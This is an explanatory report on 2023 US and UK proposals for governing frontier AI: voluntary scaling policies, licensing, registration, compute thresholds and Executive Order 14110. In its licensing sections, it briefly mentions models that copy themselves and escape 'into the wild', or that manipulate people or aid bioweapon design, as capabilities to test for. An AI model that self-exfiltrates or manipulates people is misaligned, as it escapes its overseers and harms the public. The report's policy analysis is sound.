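# Voluntary Scaling Policies and Licensing Proposals for Frontier AI in the US and UK, 2023

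## What was proposed in 2023, and the terms needed to compare it

In 2023, two kinds of plan for controlling the most capable AI systems appeared in the United States and the United Kingdom. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies proposed that the state should license advanced AI, so that nobody could build or release it without permission, or at least keep a register of it. Developers also began to publish rules of their own. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first scaling policy, a developer's published rule that ties further training or release of its models to safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic called its document a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, and took the idea from ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR.

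Voluntary scaling policies and licensing can complement each other or compete. A developer might adopt a scaling policy while waiting for a licensing law, or might cite the policy to legislators as a reason not to pass one. Working out which approach developers took requires knowing what a licence is, what else a government might have asked for, and who proposed what and when.

### Frontier models and the size of a training run

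A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Because the most capable models keep changing, a rule about frontier models needs a fixed reference point. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out promises companies made that July, used named products as the reference point. Promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, so, taken literally, they excluded every model already available. The examples of released models were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2.

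To make such a model, a developer runs a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers carry out. A common rough estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of word-pieces in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion word-pieces, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP (3 followed by 23 zeros).

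A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. It appeals to people who draft laws because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, but computation is only a proxy for danger. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, established by testing, above which a duty or a commitment applies. Anthropic (2023) drew one between a model whose bioweapon instructions add nothing to what a search engine offers and a model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. A capability threshold is much closer to what people fear, but someone has to run the test well. ARC Evals acknowledged in the post now published as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

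Anthropic's policy also set the intervals between tests in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, a run of a given size with that method counts double.

### From a promise to a licence

The proposals of 2023 differ most in how much power they would have given the state. They fall on a ladder with four rungs.

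A voluntary commitment is the least binding arrangement. A supermarket that promises to sell only free-range eggs, for example, can drop the promise next year and face only some bad press and a few lost customers. A scaling policy is a voluntary commitment, however strict its contents.

Registration is a legal duty to tell the state about a model or a training run, but not to get its permission. Parents, for example, must register a birth, and the registrar has no power to object to it.

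Mandatory testing adds a standard that the product has to meet. A carmaker in the United States must build to federal safety standards and itself certify that it has done so. No official approves the car first, but the government can test it afterwards and order a recall. The rules for aircraft are stricter, and the maker needs a certificate from the federal regulator before its design can enter service. Anthropic compared its own policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. But the law compels those makers, whereas Anthropic's tests rested on a decision of its own board, which the board could change after consulting the Long Term Benefit Trust.

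Licensing is the strictest option. It is a legal rule that nobody may carry on an activity without prior permission, which the state can refuse, attach conditions to or withdraw. A driving licence is a familiar example, but two politicians in 2023 cited nuclear power. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs construction and issues the licence (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*, a rush transcript). Three weeks later Lucy Powell, the British Labour Party's shadow culture secretary, wanted an arm's-length body to license AI developers in the way that Britain governs medicines and nuclear power, according to The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023).

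A proposal's label does not reliably show whether it is for registration or licensing. The one-page framework from Senator Blumenthal's office, a central US proposal of autumn 2023, would have companies "register" with an oversight body, under a heading about a "licensing regime". A scheme is licensing if an authority can refuse permission before the developer goes ahead, and registration if officials must accept everyone who fills in the form.

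### Support for regulation and support for licensing

Nearly everyone at the May hearing supported regulation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, said in his opening remarks that Congress could require companies to test their systems and disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, restrict some uses, and make companies liable for harm. None of these measures requires licensing, so a company could support all of them and still oppose it.

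Two of the witnesses supported regulation but held very different views of it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in his opening statement that the government might combine licensing with testing for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* (2023) reports that he wanted the safeguards to block models able to copy themselves and escape "into the wild". When Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman answered that the company had been calling for it. He also agreed with Graham's proposal for an agency that could revoke the licence.

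Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and no regulation of the technology itself. Graham asked whether there should be an agency for AI, and she said she did not think so. When he pressed her about a licence, Hendrix reports, she allowed that some tools might "potentially" need one. Graham was plainly surprised, but IBM's position was coherent. The headline "AI companies call for regulation" would have been accurate for both witnesses.

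A developer that says it supports regulation has therefore not taken a position on licensing. Whether a scaling policy complements or replaces a law depends on what the law requires. The same policy could complement a disclosure law, which would oblige the developer to publish test results it already has, and also be used to argue that a licence is unnecessary.

### The events of 2023

- 16 May: Altman suggests licensing and testing to a US Senate subcommittee.
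- 5 June: Powell calls for the UK to license developers of advanced AI.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 8 September: Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announce a framework for a US AI law, with licensing in it.
- 19 September: Anthropic publishes its responsible scaling policy.
- 26 September: ARC Evals publishes its general account of what such a policy should contain.
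- 30 October: President Biden signs an executive order on AI that includes reporting duties for developers of very large models.
- 1–2 November: The UK government hosts an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

These events differ greatly in weight. Altman and Powell made suggestions. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was an outline. *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, published by the senator's office, quotes him calling it "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation". Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, reported that he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* reports that the prime minister announced at Bletchley that governments and companies had agreed on safety checks for new models, while Labour complained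 that he was in no hurry to legislate. Of the eight events, only the executive order led to a legal duty on developers, which was to report. Neither country enacted a licensing requirement for frontier models that year.

Anthropic published its policy eleven days after the senators announced their framework, but the policy was probably not a reply. Anthropic had worked on the document with ARC Evals and had its board approve it, and eleven days is very little time for both. Licensing had been under discussion since May, however, so the general prospect of a law could have influenced the policy.

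### The White House commitments

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the companies that signed in July as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises. They would have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, fund research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined on 12 September.

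None of the eight promises required a company to stop training or withhold a model after a bad test result, but the scaling policies went further. For its next level of risk, Anthropic promised not to deploy a model that red-teamers could put to catastrophic misuse, contrasting this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

No statute required the companies to keep their promises either. Fortune (2023) observed on the day that some of the promises called for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Federal Trade Commission might still have acted against a company that broke its word, since it can punish deceptive business practices. But a company can avoid that risk by promising less, and the power to punish misleading statements gives nobody authority to stop an unsafe release in advance.

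### Complement, substitute and three separate questions

A voluntary policy is a complement if it is meant to operate alongside binding law or to prepare for it. It is a substitute if someone offers it as a reason not to legislate, or if it works that way in practice.

Both ideas came up at the May hearing, before any developer had published a scaling policy. Blumenthal told the industry that it did not have to wait for Congress, and Altman said companies had their own responsibility, whatever Congress did. Neither man proposed giving up on legislation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the third witness, was more suspicious. He said the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us" and asked why anyone should trust them.

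As worded, the July commitments are complements to regulation. The White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". If no law is passed, the commitments continue, and an arrangement that the White House and the companies described as temporary takes the place of a law, with no regulator and no penalties.

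Arguments about scaling policies often confuse what developers intended, what they said, and what effect the policies had. A company can sincerely want a licensing law and say so in public, yet make the law less likely by publishing a voluntary policy, because legislators see the policy and turn to something more urgent. This effect is called displacement, meaning that voluntary rules make later law less likely or less strict. It is distinct from federal pre-emption, in which a US federal law overrides state laws. The reverse can also happen. A company might publish a policy in the hope of keeping regulators away and instead give them a starting point for legislation. ARC Evals openly hoped that voluntary policies would inform regulation in something like this way, describing them as a testbed for processes that later regulation could adopt.

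### What each kind of evidence can show

The texts of the proposals and policies are the most reliable evidence for comparing them. They can show what a licence would have required of a developer and how much of that a scaling policy already contained. A policy that gives no outsider the power to refuse a release lacks the central feature of a licence, whatever good intentions it states. But the texts are weak evidence of motive, and they don't show how legislators reacted to them.

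Statements by developers are more direct evidence of intention, but they are easy to make and become dated. In May 2025 Altman testified in the Senate for the first time since 2023, and Fortune (2025) reports that he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI. Wanting a licence is compatible with disliking bad rules, but his 2023 statements are evidence only of his position that year. A single document can also contain text from different dates. The ARC Evals post of 26 September includes a plain denial that such policies are intended "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future", but METR discloses in a footnote that this paragraph was edited on 26 October, after readers worried that the post would give the opposite impression. The denial is good evidence of what ARC Evals wanted readers to believe by late October, but weaker evidence of how the idea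 came across when it was new.

Theory and experiments on self-regulation address the third question, about effect. Researchers can't observe whether Congress or Parliament would have done more in 2023 without the scaling policies. They can study whether voluntary action weakens support for binding rules in other industries or among experimental participants, and work out when a company gains by moving first. These findings make it more or less plausible that voluntary policies displaced binding rules in AI, but they don't establish that this happened.

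A company's response to a bill that would bind it is harder to fake than testimony about regulation in general, because supporting the bill, opposing it or asking for changes each has consequences that such testimony does not. But a developer may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, so the amendments it requests matter more than whether it finally supports the bill. Asking for clearer definitions, for example, is different from asking the drafters to remove the regulator's power to refuse. Most of this evidence also comes from after 2023, when the companies were richer and the politics had changed, so it is a better guide to what developers came to want than to what they had in mind when they published their first policies.

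## US licensing proposals: what the texts would have required

The American licensing proposals of 2023 were short. Altman's was a few sentences of testimony, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework fits on one page. Single words therefore determine whether a developer would have needed permission, for which models, and what would have happened if it went ahead without it.

### Altman's versions of a licence

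Altman's written statement for the May hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for powerful models. In the opening statement he read aloud, he instead said "licensing and testing requirements", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Neither statement mentioned a new federal agency. Graham raised that idea, and Altman later proposed an agency himself when Senator John Kennedy asked which two or three rules each witness would make.

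| | Written testimony | Opening statement | Answer to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Licensing or registration | Licensing and testing | Licensing |
| Scope | Development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities | The same | "Any effort" above a certain scale of capabilities |
| Who runs it | No body named | No body named | A new agency |
| Safety standards | Experts and organisations write and update them, with government help | No detail | Specific tests that a model has to pass before release |
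| Outside checks | External testing before release | No detail | Independent audits |
| Power to withdraw a licence | No mention | No mention | Yes |

The "or" in the written version matters most, because it means Congress could have met Altman's written request by setting up a register with no power to stop anything. The written testimony also pairs the requirements with "incentives for full compliance". These make more sense alongside a register than a licensing authority, which has less need of them because a company that breaks the conditions can lose its permission to operate.

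Altman's answer to Kennedy is much closer to the approval of a new drug. An agency would issue the licence, the model would have to pass named tests, such as whether it can copy itself and escape, and outside experts would check the results. Reporters repeated this version. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported that Altman proposed a "U.S. or global agency" with power to revoke licences, and two years later Fortune still described the proposal as a federal agency for licensing and auditing models.

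It is hard to know which version OpenAI wanted. The written text is probably the better guide to what the company had decided beforehand. But Senator Kennedy's open question didn't require Altman to mention a licence, so Altman wasn't just being polite when he did.

Every version of the proposal from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, depends on a threshold. He placed it above the products OpenAI was then selling, so the company would not yet have needed a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that he wanted the scheme for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, rather than for what models could do at the time. He said getting there might take a long time.

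Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define the models that would need a licence. Altman said that a threshold based on the amount of computation would be easiest to set, though it would have to change, and that he would prefer a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named a model that could help create new biological agents and one that could persuade or manipulate people. The second example is hard to reconcile with his answer to Hirono. Earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, so a test based on persuasion might already have required a licence for GPT-4.

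### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In May, Hawley doubted that an agency would work because, he said, agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. He preferred to let people sue. In September, he and Blumenthal published a framework that included both an agency and lawsuits. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a copy in an archive of AI laws and proposals, dates the framework to 7 September and lists its status a year later as proposed and not enacted.

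Licensing is the first of five headings on the page from the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Two kinds of company would have to register with an independent oversight body: those developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and those developing models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators and Altman both favoured "licensing", but Altman's scheme would not have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The facial recognition clause is a further difference, because it would require even a small company with a modest model to register if it sold to police forces, for example.

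A licence would depend on the developer keeping up four programmes.

- Risk management: the company looks for ways its model could do harm and acts on what it finds.
- Pre-deployment testing: it tests the model before release.
- Data governance: it keeps control of the data that go into the model.
- Adverse incident reporting: it reports failures and harms.

The senators gave only the names of the programmes, so these descriptions follow the ordinary meaning of the terms.

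The oversight body could audit companies seeking a licence and would report on the technology and its economic effects, including effects on jobs. The senators suggested "considering" whether state attorneys general should also have power to enforce the rules. Both men had held that office, and Blumenthal told a September hearing that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for its powers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). That affection may partly explain the suggestion, but state enforcers would also give the public somebody to turn to if the federal body became too close to the companies. The body's own staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, intended to reduce capture (control of a regulator by the industry it regulates) and the revolving door (officials leaving for jobs in that industry).

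The second heading, on liability, would let both the oversight body and private citizens sue AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognised harm. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The remaining headings would restrict exports of advanced models and hardware to adversaries such as China and Russia, require developers to disclose their models' limits and give researchers access to data, and give consumers notice and human review when AI makes decisions about them. None of these four headings depends on licensing, so Congress could have passed them without the first.

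### What the framework leaves open

The senators' framework would have required testing, but it did not state what result would count as a failure, or whether the oversight body could refuse a licence to a careful company with a dangerous model. A company could train a model more capable than GPT-4 and find in testing that it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company had a testing programme and the other three required programmes, it would still meet every stated condition for a licence. Altman's answer to Kennedy was stricter on this point, since he wanted tests that a model has to pass.

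The framework includes some power to refuse a licence. Licences would be "conditioned" on four programmes, so a company without them couldn't get one, and the phrase "companies seeking licenses" implies that some might be refused. This is licensing if the test is whether an authority can refuse, though the only stated ground for refusal is a missing programme.

How registration relates to the licence is less clear. Licensing requirements "include" registering information about models, so a company might register first and then apply, or registering might be most of what the licence involves. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes companies registering and then "pursu[ing] a license". That is a sensible reading, but the proposal does not specify that order.

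The framework also has no compute threshold, and a developer could not tell from the word "sophisticated" whether its next model was covered. The licensing duty falls on companies "developing" models, which suggests they would need a licence early in the process, but the only required testing comes before release. A company could therefore read the framework as allowing training without a licence. The licence appears to be for the company rather than for each model, since the audits are of companies. If so, one licence could cover any number of models, and the regulator would not have to make a new decision about each one.

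The framework also has no stated penalty for training without a licence. Its liability clauses apply to harm, and it includes no fine or order to stop for a company that ignored the oversight body and trained a model but hurt nobody.

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated their one-page framework to attract comment. Kennedy thought Congress was not nearly ready to write a proper bill and would more likely take "baby steps", such as his own proposal with Senator Brian Schatz to tell consumers when they were looking at machine-generated content. The gaps in the framework make endorsements of it less meaningful, because a company that praised it in September 2023 did so before the major decisions had been made.

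### Microsoft's licences

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the hearing that the framework was a very strong step and that Congress should require licences for advanced models and for high-risk uses. He called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk cases, though not sufficient for every problem. He compared the scheme to a driving licence, saying a company could not make a model available "until you pass through that gate". On this description, a developer would need a licence to release a model but not to train one.

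Microsoft's blueprint for governing AI, published later in May 2023, went further than the senators in one respect, proposing licences for the data centres that run highly capable models as well as for the models themselves. By September Smith was describing a "Know Your Cloud" rule, under which such systems would run in secure data centres. Crowell & Moring list it among the proposals in his written testimony, along with duties to know one's customers and identify AI-generated content. Licensing data centres would give the regulator a building to inspect and a second company to hold responsible. The requirement would also suit Microsoft, which rents out data centres on a very large scale, better than it would suit someone running an open model on their own machines.

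Smith wanted every existing regulator to learn to assess AI, rather than have one agency do everything. He saw no sense, for example, in moving drug approval away from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because a drug company had used AI. He regarded the voluntary commitments made at the White House in July as a complement to the law and a start on the safety controls that should accompany a licence.

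Hawley then asked Smith, Microsoft's president, to commit the company on the spot to raising the minimum age for its Bing chatbot, which both men believed was 13. Smith would not. Hawley said this amounted to asking parents to trust the company, and Smith replied that he was not asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith had answered a request for voluntary action by citing a law, whereas people usually worry that companies will use voluntary policies to put off laws.

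Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, was the third company to discuss licences at the two hearings, but it meant a different kind from the other two. Its chief scientist, William Dally, said that AI services in high-risk sectors "could be subject to enhanced licensing" when necessary, referring to industries that already have regulators. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction and did not propose a licence for building a frontier model.

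### "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, argued for binding rules on the most capable AI models. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued for acting before release because a model can develop dangerous abilities its makers didn't expect, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and a model can spread quickly once its weights are public or stolen.

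"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and some means of making developers comply. Licensing appears only as one option for compliance. The paper describes self-regulation as a useful first step that would probably not be enough. A government could instead turn the standards into law and give a supervisory authority power to punish breaches, or go further and require a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

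Under the weaker option, a developer can carry on until a supervisory authority discovers and proves a breach, whereas a licence requires the developer to satisfy the authority first. The weaker option works tolerably well for most products, because a regulator can recall a faulty car, for example. It works badly for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, and this is the paper's best argument for licensing.

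They also called for developing standards first and basing the licence on them, whereas the Blumenthal–Hawley framework starts with the licence and does not include the standards.

### Regulating uses instead

Under IBM's "precision regulation" proposal, Congress would define high-risk uses of AI, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and require impact assessments for high-risk uses, including tests for bias. IBM's Montgomery argued that existing regulators could start at once, whereas waiting for a new agency would delay action on harms already happening.

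Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or an election fraud, and said she did not see how a rule about uses would tell them apart. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list its uses in advance, and an impact assessment by each customer would come after the model was already on sale. Senator Chris Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble agency as well, she answered "Oh, absolutely." By the end of the morning, IBM's opposition to a new agency had softened since Graham's question, but Montgomery never endorsed a general licence for building models.

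### Capture, and whether exempting small developers helps

Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Marcus, who supported one, warned of regulatory capture, in which the government appears to act but nothing really happens, and the burden keeps out "the little players". Altman had just given the standard answer to this concern: put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects.

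The exemption works well against one kind of harm, the heavier burden that a fixed compliance cost places on small companies. If complying with a licence hypothetically cost $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion to spend would lose 0.5% of it, while a company with $10 million would lose half. A threshold that exempts the smaller company removes this problem.

The threshold does less for a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because such a company must eventually cross it. These are the rivals an incumbent has reason to fear. A $5 million fee would hardly matter to a company about to spend $200 million on a training run, but waiting could matter a great deal if the incumbents already hold licences and keep selling while the agency reviews the newcomer's application. Altman replied to Booker that few companies could afford to train frontier models in any case, and that a small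 number is easier to watch. Both points are fair, but they amount to accepting a concentrated industry.

The exemption for small firms does not address Hawley's separate fear that the companies would capture the agency. With small firms exempt, the agency would deal mainly with a few very rich companies, which also employ most of the people who understand the subject. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. The offer was helpful, but such offers are also how an industry comes to staff its own regulator. Conflict-of-interest rules would apply to an official who owned shares in OpenAI, but not to one who relied on the company to explain test results.

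Exemptions also carry safety risks. Altman conceded that a smaller model can still cause great harm, and he expected that a computation threshold might have to fall as methods improved. A threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover the start-ups it was meant to exempt. The senators' framework contains no exemption for small developers.

Lawsuits and state attorneys general are a better answer to Hawley's worry, because neither depends on the agency's goodwill. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. A lawsuit also requires someone to have been harmed already, which is too late for the catastrophes that Altman said licensing was meant to prevent, so the courts can supplement licensing but can't replace it.

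### Open models

Licensing fits open models badly because anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer can test a model before release, but afterwards it can't see who is using the model or withdraw it. If the state later revokes the licence, copies already downloaded are unaffected. Marcus gave the related example of Auto-GPT, free software that lets a model run programs and use the internet, which outsiders built after OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT. He wanted an agency to ask about the security risks before such a product came out, but neither he nor the senators settled whether OpenAI, the volunteers who wrote Auto-GPT, or both would hold the licence.

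Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, opposed licensing outright in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that training costs were falling, that a government could not keep capable models from unlicensed parties for long, and that licensing would meanwhile concentrate the industry. They preferred to strengthen defences where misuse does its damage.

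Licensing depends on whether the state can find and stop someone training a frontier model, and the witnesses disagreed about this. Altman told Senator Richard Durbin that the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive chips and American power over the companies gave the US a workable way to set standards, even abroad. Dally said that no nation and no company "controls a chokepoint to AI development". Each had an interest in his answer, since OpenAI was ahead and Nvidia wanted to sell chips with few conditions. They may also have been talking about different models. Altman's claim is plausible for the few largest training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips in one place, and Dally's for everything smaller. A licence could then control the newest models while they remained expensive, giving the government more time before similar abilities became cheap. That would be useful,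 but much less than the nuclear comparison implied.

### Standards that did not yet exist

In 2023, AI had no equivalent of the detailed engineering rules that inspectors use to check a nuclear reactor. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, responded to the senators' framework by pointing out that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI companies. Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing from a legal and technical perspective in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They warned more broadly that such proposals often do not fit the harm they are supposed to prevent, and that writing them out in detail exposes conflicts between the aims of regulation.

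The first disagreement was over which harms to address. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's plan for an AI bill of rights, told the Associated Press that fear of super-powerful systems was unfounded and a distraction from present problems such as discrimination. A licence that depended on tests for self-copying would not help someone who was denied a loan by a biased program. The senators tried to cover both kinds of harm, which may be why their conditions are so general.

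Requiring programmes instead of results is one way to start regulating before the science is ready, since a law can order a company to test its models even when nobody knows what the pass mark should be. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified beside Smith, said that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking and that officials who go straight to safeguards never ask whether a system should exist at all. He called such measures "half measures". He applauded the senators for combining several tools, but his criticism closely fits the four programmes.

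Marcus proposed a more demanding alternative, modelled on the FDA. The developer would write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits of its model outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would decide whether it had addressed enough of the risks. This would place the burden of proof on the company and wouldn't need a complete rule book, but it would need reviewers who can tell a good case from a bad one. Blumenthal doubted that the government would pay for them. Congress could create ten new agencies, he told the witnesses in May, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them".

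## Registration by amount of computing power

Judging a safety case takes far more experts than counting arithmetic operations, and Blumenthal doubted that the government would pay for enough of them. Several 2023 proposals therefore relied, at least in part, on a compute threshold, which would apply before anyone had decided whether a model was dangerous.

### Why computation became the trigger

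A regulator that wants to act before a model exists can use the planned amount of training computation as the trigger, because the developer has to know it to buy or rent the chips. The model's abilities are unknown until the developer has trained and tested it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that this made computation the best available first filter. It is easy to calculate, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks ability to some extent, because a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as training computation rises. Because more computation costs more, universities and most start-ups fall below a high threshold and need no special exemption.

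Written as a formula, the rough estimate of a run's size is C = 6 × N × D, with N for the number of weights (or parameters) and D for the number of word-pieces (or tokens). The six comes from what the computer does with each weight for each token: about two operations to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the weight should change. For a model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text:

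C = 6 × 10¹² × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A developer could reach the same total with half the weights and twice the text.

An inspector can also estimate the amount of computation used in training from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its top speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. The hardware estimate uses the data centre's records, so an inspector can check it against the formula, which relies on the developer's account of its model, and ask for an explanation if the two differ by a factor of ten.

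The threshold also offers some protection against evasion. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts computation to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model, which is part of what the regulator wanted. This protection holds only if the developer can't regain the lost ability using less computation than it saved.

### The registry and the licence

On 12 July 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed the simplest version of registration in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Cuéllar then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They wanted a threshold based on both size and capabilities, set "near and slightly above" GPT-4. Developers would confidentially tell a government office about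 a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. The draft EU AI Act at the time would instead have put details of such models in a public database.

Hadfield and colleagues also proposed making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A bank that bought a chatbot from an unregistered developer would be breaking the law, so it would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Customers would do much of the checking, which would make the register inexpensive to enforce.

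The penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure would include de-registration, and a de-registered model could not lawfully stay on the market, so the register would be closer to a licence than its name suggests. But officials could not de-register a model for being dangerous. The senators' framework has the same gap. The three authors presented registration as a foundation on which governments could build licensing where they saw a need for it.

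The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group founded in 2023, proposed both registration and licensing. In the group's *NAIAC Public Comment* (October 2023), its director Thomas Larsen proposed a registry of advanced chips that would record their location, owner, purpose and cluster size. Companies would also need a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model. The regulator would grant it if the company's planned safety and security measures were adequate for the expected risks. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework does not include inadequate planned measures as a ground for refusal. The chip registry would help to enforce the licence. In *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk* (2023), Larsen argued that nobody could build advanced AI in total secrecy if the regulator knew who owned the largest clusters.

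The Center for AI Policy first defined a frontier model as one that met any of several criteria, such as training on more than a trillion tokens of text or scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the group announced its launch on the forum LessWrong, it claimed that only a few large laboratories would be affected. Commenters quickly objected that the definition covered Llama 2, a family of models from Meta that thousands of people were downloading and adapting.

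The formula shows how far off the token criterion was. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The group dropped the criterion and said it would exempt existing open models. It also planned a lower tier in which developers would have to report but would not need a licence. The episode is a fair argument for counting operations, since a small model can be trained on as much text as a much larger one.

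OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman and two colleagues published six days after his Senate testimony, proposed an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability "(or resources like compute)". The three wrote that tracking computation and energy use gave some hope that such a scheme could work. They did not want licences or audits for projects below the threshold.

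They also proposed that companies could voluntarily start on parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then put those parts into effect. As stated, the voluntary step complements binding rules because it leads to them. But the post sets no date for the second step, and nothing in it would oblige a company to support a law once a legislature wrote one.

### Executive Order 14110

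President Biden signed the only one of these schemes that took legal effect in 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, whose official text is the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting duties within 90 days, which meant by 28 January 2024. Until the Secretary wrote more detailed definitions, three figures decided who had to report:

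- for AI models in general, more than 10²⁶ operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations
- for computing clusters, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, with the machines in one data centre and joined by a fast network.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order does not explain why, but these models tend to be small and specialised, and one could help somebody design a pathogen while still being far smaller than a chatbot.

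A company developing a model above the threshold, or showing an intent to develop one, had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the weights, how it secured them, the results of red-team tests, and any measures it had taken to improve those results. The owner of a large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Because developers had to report planned training and keep reporting "on an ongoing basis", the government should have heard about a very large run before it began, and again as results came in. The order set no fixed interval between reports.

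Section 4.2 did not require companies to apply for permission to do any of this or to wait after filing a report, and it gave Commerce no ground to stop a training run. If a company had reported a plan to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its tests had then shown the model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company would have had to report that result. Under Section 4.2, it could still have released the model the next day. The report would have warned officials and perhaps given them time to use some other power.

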